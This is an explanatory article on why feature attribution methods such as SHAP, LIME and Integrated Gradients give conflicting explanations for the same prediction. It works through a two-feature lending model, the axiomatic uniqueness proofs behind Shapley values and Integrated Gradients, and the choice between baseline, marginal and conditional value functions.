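# Why Feature Attribution Methods Disagree: Impossibility Theorems and Unifying Frameworks

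## What a feature attribution is and why methods disagree

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a predictive model, that describes each input's part in a single prediction. Banks, hospitals and security teams use attributions to examine models too complicated to read directly, for instance to find out why a loan applicant got a bad score. Several attribution methods are widely used, and the best known are SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. They often give different numbers for the same prediction by the same model, and sometimes disagree about which input mattered most.

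A model here is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), the prediction. Each coordinate xᵢ is a feature, such as a person's age or income. Most attribution methods also need a baseline b, a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) to compare the prediction against. Common baselines are all zeros, the population average, or rows drawn from the training data.

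### One applicant, six methods

Take a lender whose model has only two features. The risk score is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂²

where x₁ measures late payments and x₂ measures debt, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant at (1, 2) scores 1 + 1·4 = 5, so the lender refuses the loan. The baseline is (0, 0), a person with no late payments and no debt, who scores 0. Two mixed cases will come up repeatedly: f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 2) = 0. Debt on its own adds nothing to this score. It only makes late payments count for more.

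Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, analyse eight attribution methods together, and six of them are enough here. The simplest is the gradient, which is the slope of the model at the applicant's position:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

This needs no baseline. The slope for late payments is 1 + x₂² = 5, and the slope for debt is 2·x₁·x₂ = 4. Slopes depend awkwardly on units, though. If the lender recorded debt in units half the size, the applicant's debt would read 4 instead of 2 and its slope would drop to 2, although nothing about the applicant had changed. Gradient times input gets around this by multiplying each slope by the feature's value:

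gradient times inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

For the applicant that is 1·5 = 5 for late payments and 2·4 = 8 for debt.

Occlusion removes one feature and records how far the prediction falls:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Removing only the late payments lowers the score from 5 to f(0, 2) = 0, a drop of 5. Removing only the debt lowers it from 5 to f(1, 0) = 1, a drop of 4. These drops match the gradient's (5, 4) by coincidence for this applicant. At a debt of 3, occlusion would give (10, 9) and the gradient (10, 6).

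Integrated Gradients also works with slopes, but it averages them along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b)] dα

The line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) runs through the points (α, 2α). The slope for late payments at each point is 1 + 4α², which averages 7/3 along the line. Late payments increase by 1, so their attribution is 7/3. The slope for debt is 2·α·2α = 4α², which averages 4/3. Debt increases by 2, so its attribution is 8/3.

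SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the features are the players: start with all of them unknown, reveal them one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the prediction when its turn comes. The Shapley value is a feature's average added value over all possible orders. Computing it requires a value function v(S), a rule that gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The formula is

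φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The simplest value function puts unknown features at their baseline values. The lender's model then has just two orders to average. With late payments first, late payments add 1 and debt adds the remaining 4. With debt first, debt adds 0 and late payments add all 5. The averages are 3 and 2. A realistic model has far more orders than this, and SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample.

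LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the complicated one. The procedure makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, with more weight on copies that stay close to the original. In one version, zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if the copy has the baseline value instead. The attributions are the coefficients a₁, …, a_d that minimise

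Σ_z π(z) · [ f(copy z) − a₀ − a₁z₁ − … − a_d z_d ]²

where π(z) is the weight on each copy. The answer depends on those weights. The applicant has four possible copies, with scores 0, 1, 0 and 5. Equal weights give (3, 2), the same as the Shapley values. If each removed feature halves the weight, the result is (11/3, 8/3). LIME has no row in the table below for that reason.

| Method | Late payments (x₁) | Debt (x₂) | Sum | Top feature |
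|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 4 | 9 | Late payments |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 8 | 13 | Debt |
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | 9 | Late payments |
| Integrated Gradients | 7/3 | 8/3 | 5 | Debt |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 5 | Late payments |

In the last two rows, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, meaning that their attributions add up to exactly the 5 points that separate the applicant from the baseline. Yet a lender who relied on Shapley values would name late payments as the main reason for the refusal, while one who relied on Integrated Gradients would name debt.

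Both calculations are correct. Of the applicant's 5 points, 1 comes from late payments alone. The other 4 come from the product x₁·x₂², which is zero unless both features are present, and the model doesn't determine how to divide them between the features. The Shapley value splits them evenly. Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 to late payments and 8/3 to debt, because debt is squared in the product. Occlusion gives all 4 points to each feature, so its total is 9.

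Attributions also depend on the baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline. In the lender's model, for example, if the baseline is someone with the applicant's debt but no late payments, (0, 2), then occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all assign zero to debt.

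### How often it happens

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreement. By disagreement, the interviewees meant that the top features were different, came in a different order, or had opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of them expected the raw numbers to differ, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of quantity.

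The same team then measured disagreement across six methods: the ones defined above, but with occlusion replaced by SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They compared whole rankings mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods order the features identically, around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. On a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative correlation for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse on a classifier of news articles, where every word is a feature. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same rank in both explanations.

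Some pairs of methods agreed much more than others. On the tabular data, gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, while the plain gradient consistently disagreed with both. The lender's table shows the same split, since the first two methods rank debt highest and the gradient ranks late payments highest. This systematic pattern suggests that the methods measure different things, and that their differences are not just errors in estimating the same quantity.

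Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues asked them which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know.

Attribution methods still disagree in recent measurements. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, compared LIME and SHAP on one fixed neural network and got a rank correlation of −0.137, where 0 would mean no relation. (Their wider averages, between 0.256 and 0.309, also pool different models, so they are weaker evidence about the methods.) *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* reports that, for an image classifier, correlations over 200 test images averaged 0.63 between Integrated Gradients and LIME, 0.37 between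 Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.22 between LIME and SHAP.

Attribution methods also disagree on credit risk models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features but ordered them differently, and the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. These rankings are for the whole model, so they don't show how often the two methods would give an individual applicant different main reasons.

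Methods do sometimes agree. *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*, which deals with data centres, found correlations of 0.88 to 1 among SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy the model loses when a feature's values are shuffled. LIME's correlations were lower, at 0.44 to 0.71. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found high agreement among most methods when the model predicted a quantity, and much less when it sorted cases into classes.

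Two methods can also agree closely on one measure and much less on another. In *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults*, LIME and SHAP mostly picked out the same important features but agreed on the direction of influence for only about half of them. Their outputs were typically most alike on linear models, which contain no products like the lender's x₁·x₂². The rate of disagreement therefore depends on the model, the data, the pair of methods and how agreement is measured.

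### Noise and differences between models

Explanations also vary for reasons unrelated to the choice of method, and published figures sometimes don't separate this variation from disagreement between methods. One reason is sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and the input fixed and reran SHAP, drawing a new background sample of 100 rows each time to fill in the unknown features. For a neural network on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. Results were more stable on two smaller datasets, where the usual top feature kept its place in about 96–97% of runs. LIME also varies between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a high but imperfect rank correlation of 0.944 between two LIME runs under unchanged conditions.

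Larger samples can reduce this noise but take more computing time. Some ways of reducing it also change what the attributions measure. Condensing the background data into a few clusters, for example, amounts to using a different baseline. Hwang and colleagues found that it made reruns much more consistent but often changed the top three features from those the full background data gave.

The other reason is that the model itself may change. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used only SHAP to compare models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same family tended to agree, while tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. The models only had to match on the yes-or-no prediction, not on the score behind it, so some of this disagreement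 probably reflects real differences in what the models compute. Those differences matter a great deal to an applicant, but they come from the models rather than the attribution method.

Late payments and debt swap places in the lender's table even though there is only one formula and the arithmetic is exact, so neither noise nor a change of model can explain the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues also guarded against both by comparing methods on the same model and running the sampling-based ones either until the results settled or with far more samples than earlier work recommended.

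The remaining disagreement comes from differences in definition, which more data and faster computers will not remove. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, since each defines importance through choices such as the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature or the path between two inputs. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement mainly to how methods treat interactions and dependence between features.

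That leaves the questions of what each method measures and whether any single method, existing or future, could serve every purpose people use attributions for. Those purposes range from ranking the causes of a refusal to predicting what would happen if the applicant paid off some debt.

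## The properties attributions are asked to satisfy

Researchers usually defend an attribution method by listing properties, or axioms, that any sensible method should have and proving that only theirs has them all. They borrowed this kind of argument from economists, who use it to decide how to divide a shared cost among the people who caused it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients each have a uniqueness proof, yet they attribute the same loan refusal mainly to different features.

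In the table, φᵢ(f) is the attribution of feature i under the model f, for one fixed input x and baseline b.

| Property | Condition | One-line test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (efficiency) | Σφᵢ(f) = f(x) − f(b) | Add up the attributions and compare the total with the change in the prediction |
| Additivity | φᵢ(f + g) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(g) | Explain two models separately, then explain their sum |
| Linearity | If f is a sum of one-feature functions, φᵢ depends only on feature i's function | In such a model, alter one feature's function; the other attributions should stay put |
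| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and bᵢ = bⱼ, then φᵢ = φⱼ | Give two interchangeable features the same values; they should get equal credit |
| Dummy | If f never depends on xᵢ, then φᵢ = 0 | Add a column that the model ignores; it should get zero |
| Sensitivity | If x and b differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(b), then φᵢ ≠ 0 | Change one feature so that the prediction moves; that feature should get some credit |
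| Implementation invariance | If f and g agree on every input, then φᵢ(f) = φᵢ(g) | Rewrite the model without changing its outputs, and explain it again |

Many papers also call additivity "linearity", but additivity is a much stronger property. It applies to any two models, while linearity applies only to models of the form f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Additivity and dummy together imply linearity: additivity splits the explanation into d explanations, each for a model that uses a single feature, and dummy gives zero to all the other features. The reverse doesn't hold, because linearity places no condition on models that contain products of different features. The theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues about complete and linear methods requires only linearity, so giving up additivity alone doesn't avoid it.

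All five methods in the lender's table satisfy additivity, linearity, symmetry, dummy and implementation invariance. Only Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are complete. The two methods that use the slope at the applicant's own position also fail sensitivity. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) rejected them for this reason when they introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their example amounts to the model min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. The output goes from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at an input of 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so these methods give the model's only feature no credit. LIME can do the same if all its altered copies land on a flat stretch.

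Implementation invariance rules out two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both pass credit backwards through a neural network one layer at a time, so their results can depend on the network's wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same function in different ways and explained both at the input (3, 1). Integrated Gradients gave attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation each gave different attributions for the two.

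Completeness does not in general imply sensitivity, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, although Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity as a special case of completeness. For example, a method that always attributes the whole difference to late payments is complete, but it attributes nothing to debt even when only the debt has changed. Completeness does imply sensitivity if features at their baseline value get zero attribution, as they do under Integrated Gradients and under Shapley values with a single baseline.

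### Shapley's uniqueness proof

Shapley's theorem is about games rather than models. A game assigns a value v(S) to each set S of known features, with v = 0 when nothing is known. In the applicant's game, v is 0 when nothing is known, 1 when only late payments are known, 0 when only debt is known, and 5 when both are known. The axioms are completeness, symmetry, dummy and additivity, all restated for v. For instance, two features are symmetric if adding either one to any set of other features produces the same value.

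The proof relies on very simple games. The unanimity game u_T is worth 1 if every feature in the set T is known, and 0 otherwise. It takes three steps:

1. Write v as a sum of pieces c_T·u_T. There is exactly one way to do this, and each c_T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller sets inside T. The applicant's game has a piece worth 1 for late payments alone, nothing for debt alone, and a piece worth 5 − 1 − 0 = 4 for the pair.
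2. Divide each piece. Features outside T never change its value, so dummy gives them zero. Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and completeness makes each share c_T/|T|.
3. Add the shares together, as additivity requires. Feature i gets the sum of c_T/|T| over all the sets T that contain it.

Late payments get 1 + 4/2 = 3 and debt gets 4/2 = 2, the same values as averaging over the two orders gives. None of the steps leaves a choice, so at most one rule can satisfy the four axioms, and averaging over orders does.

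The same argument applies when a model has several outputs, such as the risk of default and the likely size of the loss. In *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that the four axioms then require a separate explanation for each output. If a piece of the game affects only the default risk, equal shares of that piece contain only default risk. A joint explanation that moved credit from one output to the other would break an axiom. Biccari and colleagues present the result as conditional on the axioms, and note that anyone who wants joint explanations can relax completeness or additivity.

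This proof depends heavily on additivity. Without it, a lender with two features could credit each feature with what it adds on its own, then divide the rest in proportion to those amounts, or equally if both are zero. This rule is complete and satisfies symmetry and dummy. It is even linear, because when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, nothing is left to divide. For the applicant, late payments add 1 on their own and debt adds 0, so late payments also get all of the remaining 4, and the answer is (5, 0). Of these properties, only additivity rules out that answer, because explaining x₁ and x₁·x₂² separately would give (1, 0) and (2, 2), which sum to (3, 2).

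### Integrated Gradients and the straight path

Integrated Gradients belongs to a family called path methods. Choose a route γ(t) from the baseline to the input, and credit each feature with the change in the prediction that its own movement causes along the way:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

Completeness then follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the small changes along the route add up to the whole change. Different routes divide that change differently. The attribution is (1, 4) if the applicant's late payments rise before the debt, and (5, 0) if the debt rises first. The Shapley value averages the attributions from these two routes, while Integrated Gradients uses the straight line.

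To justify the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues first used Eric Friedman's 2004 result from cost sharing that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, additivity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Suppose two features start and end equal along another path, but one is ahead for part of the way. If a model multiplies the two and its output changes only during that stretch, the slope for each feature is the other feature's progress. The lagging feature therefore has the steeper slope and gets more credit, although the model treats the two identically.

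Both stages had gaps. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more and that cost shares are never negative, but a model's output can fall when an input increases. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that once negative attributions are possible, routes that double back also satisfy the four properties. In the lender's model, for example, a route could go from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to the applicant at (1, 2), return to the start through (0, 2), and then go through (1, 0) to the applicant again. This route gives late payments −3 and debt 8, which sum to 5 as required, even though late payments never lower the score in this model.

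Their repair adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative attribution if the model never decreases on the way from baseline to input. Adding a steep enough linear function makes any smooth model non-decreasing, so the proof can apply Friedman's theorem to the sum and then use additivity to subtract the linear part. The remaining methods are averages over paths along which no feature reverses direction. The Shapley value is one of them, so this stage does not settle the choice between the two methods.

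Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the gap in the other stage. Symmetry applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. The applicant has 1 for late payments and 2 for debt, so symmetry does not restrict the path. Their counterexample is a formula that gives a straight line whenever symmetry applies and a curve otherwise. For the applicant, the curve is (t², t² + t), and it produces attributions of about (2.63, 2.37). This makes late payments the main reason, whereas debt was the main reason with the straight line. Lerma and Lucas call the curve artificial and see no reason to use it, but it satisfies the original definition.

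Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units or zero point not change its attribution. The lender can then measure debt in units twice as large, which puts the applicant at (1, 1). Symmetry now applies and requires the route to be the diagonal. Converting back to the old units turns the diagonal into the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 2). This proves that Integrated Gradients is unique among methods that use a single route that never doubles back. The restriction to a single route is necessary because the Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and scale invariance.

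Proving completeness also requires care because many neural networks have kinks where no slope exists. The model max(x₁, x₂) has no slope for either feature anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂, which contains the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients is undefined for that path. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for models whose steepness is limited, provided the slopes exist at almost every point of the path.

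### How two methods can both be unique

The two methods differ only over the term x₁·x₂². In Shapley's game, this term is a single unanimity piece in which the features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires an equal split. As a function, x₁·x₂² isn't symmetric, because swapping the features turns it into x₂·x₁². The symmetry axiom for models therefore doesn't apply, and Integrated Gradients can give 1/3 of the term to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂ without violating it.

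Those fractions follow a general rule that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive. For a product of powers measured from the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a share equal to its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. The Shapley value gives every feature in the product an equal share. The two methods therefore agree on x₁·x₂ and on any sum of such products in which no exponent exceeds one. They disagree most when the exponents are far apart. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, Integrated Gradients assigns 100/101 of the total to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns it half, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think looks naive.

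But exponents partly reflect how someone chose to record the data. If the lender stored the square of debt instead of debt, the term would be an ordinary product, Integrated Gradients would split it equally, and the applicant's attributions would become (3, 2). The decisions would stay the same, but the main reason would switch from debt to late payments. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, since it covers changes of units but not squares or logarithms. The Shapley value is (3, 2) either way, but it uses only the four corner cases, so it ignores everything the model does between them.

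Other axioms pull in opposite directions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define two that sound equally reasonable:

- Proportionality: if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions should be proportional to the feature values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), Integrated Gradients gives 9 and 18, as this requires. The Shapley value gives 10 and 17.
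- Demand monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers the prediction, raising it should never lower that feature's attribution. Take the model min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, and let x₂ rise from 0.5 to 3. The prediction rises from 0.5 to 1, but under Integrated Gradients the credit for x₂ falls from 0.5 to 0. Under the Shapley value it rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only baseline method that satisfies proportionality, additivity, completeness, scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) treats demand monotonicity as the distinguishing feature of Shapley values computed with a single baseline. The choice of axioms determines the method, so a uniqueness proof can't settle which method to use. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that preferring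 one method's result to the other's is somewhat subjective. Their example was min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients credits only x₁ and the Shapley value credits both variables equally.

### Why should contributions add up?

Completeness assumes that a prediction divides into separate contributions. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no reason to expect this when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. They are writing about importance across a whole population, but the same objection applies to single predictions. The Shapley values of 3 and 2 sum correctly, but neither equals the effect of any single change to the application. Occlusion's 5 and 4 do measure the effects of specific changes, though their sum is too large.

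Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also argue from how people explain things. Suppose beetles grow long wings if the temperature is right and they have at least one of two mutations, and one long-winged beetle has both. People tend to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary on its own. Kumar and colleagues think dividing the outcome among all three causes conflicts with this habit. The conflict is milder than it sounds, because temperature still gets the largest Shapley value. With a baseline where all three causes are absent, the values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Occlusion gives 1, 0 and 0, which is closer to what people say.

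Sundararajan and Najmi had already defended completeness on the grounds that it is part of how they frame the problem, which is to apportion the entire difference between two predictions. That is a fair defence, but it applies to that particular question and not to explanation in general. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when someone uses the score as a number, as an insurer does in setting a premium. The lender only needs to know which side of the cutoff an applicant falls on, so the case for dividing up all 5 points is weaker.

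Critics object that additivity has no obvious meaning, since adding two games together rarely corresponds to anything a user cares about. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". They also show that when a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, and unknown features are averaged out, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction whatever its value. If two features have values 100 and 0.02, the prediction is 2 and each gets 1. Yet raising the small feature by 1 would add 100 to the prediction, while raising the large one by 1 would add only 0.02. A defender can reply that equal credit is right because neither feature has any effect without the other. Both descriptions are accurate, but the Shapley values don't show which change would matter most.

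Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for models that are sums. Without it, a rule could give zero to unused features and equal shares to the rest, which would assign 50.5 to each term of 100x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1). Sundararajan and Najmi similarly argue for the axiom on the grounds that an explanation should preserve the model's linear structure. For sums of one-feature functions, though, linearity is enough to rule out the equal-shares rule, and the proportional rule that gave the applicant (5, 0) is linear but not additive. The argument for full additivity is stronger when the model is an average of several others, because additivity then makes its explanation the average of theirs.

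A stronger defence of the Shapley value replaces additivity with monotonicity. This requires that if a feature adds at least as much in one game as in another, whichever other features are known, it gets at least as much credit. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) states that monotonicity, completeness and dummy determine the Shapley value. Those three aren't quite enough, because always revealing late payments first also satisfies them and gives (1, 4). Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the result does hold with symmetry in place of dummy. The proportional rule violates monotonicity. Debt adds 0 alone and 4 after late payments, both in the lender's full model and in the term x₁·x₂² by itself, but the rule gives debt 0 in one case and 2 in the other. For anyone who thinks a feature's credit should depend only on what that feature adds, monotonicity is a reason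 to use the Shapley value that doesn't rest on mathematical convenience.

Even then, the axioms constrain only how to divide the game's payoff, and someone must first build the game from the model by choosing a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi show that under some choices, a feature the model never uses can receive a large attribution, although the division satisfies all of Shapley's axioms.

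## What it means to remove a feature

Shapley's theorem divides up the payoff of a game and assumes there is a payoff v(S) for every set S of known features. A trained model provides only one of these payoffs, the prediction when all the features are known. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, explain that most prediction functions need a value for every feature. The lender's formula, for example, returns nothing if the debt field is blank. A model with d features has 2ᵈ sets, and somebody has to decide what the output would be for all but one of them. The rule for deciding these outputs is the value function, which Sarpong and Commey describe as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation.

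### Three value functions

Three rules are common:

Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's known values, b_rest for the baseline's values of the other features, X for a random person from the data, and E for an average over such people.

Suppose the lender knows only the applicant's late payments. Under the marginal rule, it replaces the late payments in every row of its customer data with the applicant's figure, runs the model on the edited rows and averages the scores. Under the conditional rule, it averages the scores of only those customers with the same late payments as the applicant. If people who pay late also tend to owe more, the conditional average will reflect a higher debt than the marginal one. Many papers call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold", and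 conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold".

The rules sometimes agree. Herren and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values equal baseline Shapley values averaged over the data, because averaging the Shapley values gives the same result as averaging the predictions first. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the marginal and conditional rules coincide when the features are independent. For a linear model, the marginal rule is the same as using the average person as the baseline. The lender's model isn't linear, and the average of squared debt is not the square of average debt, so those two rules can differ for it even when the features are independent.

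### Credit for a feature the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example in which the rules for removing a feature give different results. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1).

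| Known features | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal rule sets x₂ to 1 and leaves x₁ at 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average is 0.5. The conditional rule averages over people with x₂ = 1, who all have x₁ = 1, so the average is 1. Revealing x₂ therefore adds nothing under the marginal rule, and x₁ adds 0.5 whether it is revealed first or second. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 when the two orders are averaged.

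The dummy axiom still holds here because it applies to the game, and x₂ isn't a dummy in the conditional game, where revealing it first raises the payoff. The narrow linearity condition, which covers only sums of one-feature functions, fails. The model is such a sum, x₁ plus zero, but the credit for x₂ comes entirely from the function of x₁. Conditional Shapley values still satisfy additivity, which many papers call linearity, as long as the list of features stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample to additivity explains each model using only the features that model reads, so the list changes when they add the models.

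Sundararajan and Najmi collected many published methods that apply Shapley's formula to different games. Some retrain the model for every subset of features, some use a baseline, and others average over real or invented distributions. Even the sum of the attributions can differ. For the model x₁·x₂ with the data above, the average prediction is 0.5 over real rows but 0.25 if each feature is drawn separately, so the attributions at (1, 1) sum to 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, with so many variants, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one method.

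They favour the baseline rule and prove a uniqueness theorem for it, using axioms that apply to the model itself. Someone must still choose the baseline, which they see as an advantage. For example, a lender explaining a refusal can pick a baseline with the applicant's own age, which guarantees that age gets no credit and keeps the explanation to things the applicant can change. When no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over several.

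### The causal argument for marginal averaging

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but their software used the marginal rule as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. Their argument has three premises:

1. An explanation should show how the model's inputs cause its output. These inputs are the numbers someone feeds to the program, as distinct from the person's real characteristics.
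2. Measuring what an input causes requires setting it to a value. Merely observing the value isn't enough, because the observation also carries information about the other inputs.
3. Setting one input leaves the others alone. Typing in a new figure for late payments doesn't alter the figure for debt, so the remaining inputs keep their usual distribution, including the correlations among themselves.

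In Judea Pearl's notation for interventions, it follows that E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which is the marginal rule. The argument does not require knowing what causes what in the applicant's life.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models, taking αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the correct attribution for a feature with coefficient αᵢ. The marginal values were closer to it. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the test is circular and adds no support to the causal argument.

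It is sound for someone who wants to know what the program does with its inputs. But an applicant may also care about causes outside the program. Late payments that bring penalty fees also raise debt, and a marginal value leaves out this indirect effect. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) makes this objection, and also criticizes conditional values for "causal reversion", in which credit passes from an effect to its cause.

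*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another rule, which sets the known features by intervention in the real world and lets their effects spread to the other features. In the example above, this gives (0.5, 0) if x₁ causes x₂ or a hidden factor drives both, and (0.25, 0.25) if x₂ causes x₁. To use this rule, the lender would have to know which of these is true.

### The argument for conditional averaging

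A risk score usually estimates an outcome given everything the lender knows about a person. The argument for the conditional rule is that if the lender knows less, the score should become the best estimate from the remaining information. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) prove in *Explaining by Removing* that the conditional rule is then the only one consistent with the laws of probability. The expected outcome for people who share the values x_S is the average of their individual expected outcomes, so v(S) must be the average of f over those people.

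The marginal rule breaks this requirement whenever features depend on each other. In the example, it predicts 0.5 for a person with x₂ = 1, although every such person scores 1. A fixed baseline is consistent with the laws of probability, but only for an imaginary population in which everyone has the baseline values.

Covert and colleagues concede that the conditional rule can make unused features look important, and that other rules may suit people who want to know how the model calculates its output. So the two sides mostly disagree about which question to answer. Janzing and colleagues treat the model as a mechanism with inputs, while in the probability argument it is a source of estimates about people. Neither side's proof shows that the other's question is a bad one.

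The conditional rule is also harder to apply. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated. Approximating it with only exact matches in the data can fail badly. Suppose the applicant is in the data and no other customer shares any of their exact values. Whichever feature comes first then narrows the data to the applicant's own row and gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model computes.

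Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset would make all ten attributions identical. Accepting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be. Their linear model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule also gave credit to the other seven.

### Inputs that cannot exist

The main objection to marginal averaging is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the example, it evaluates (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the importance score depends on what the model predicts for these pregnant men.

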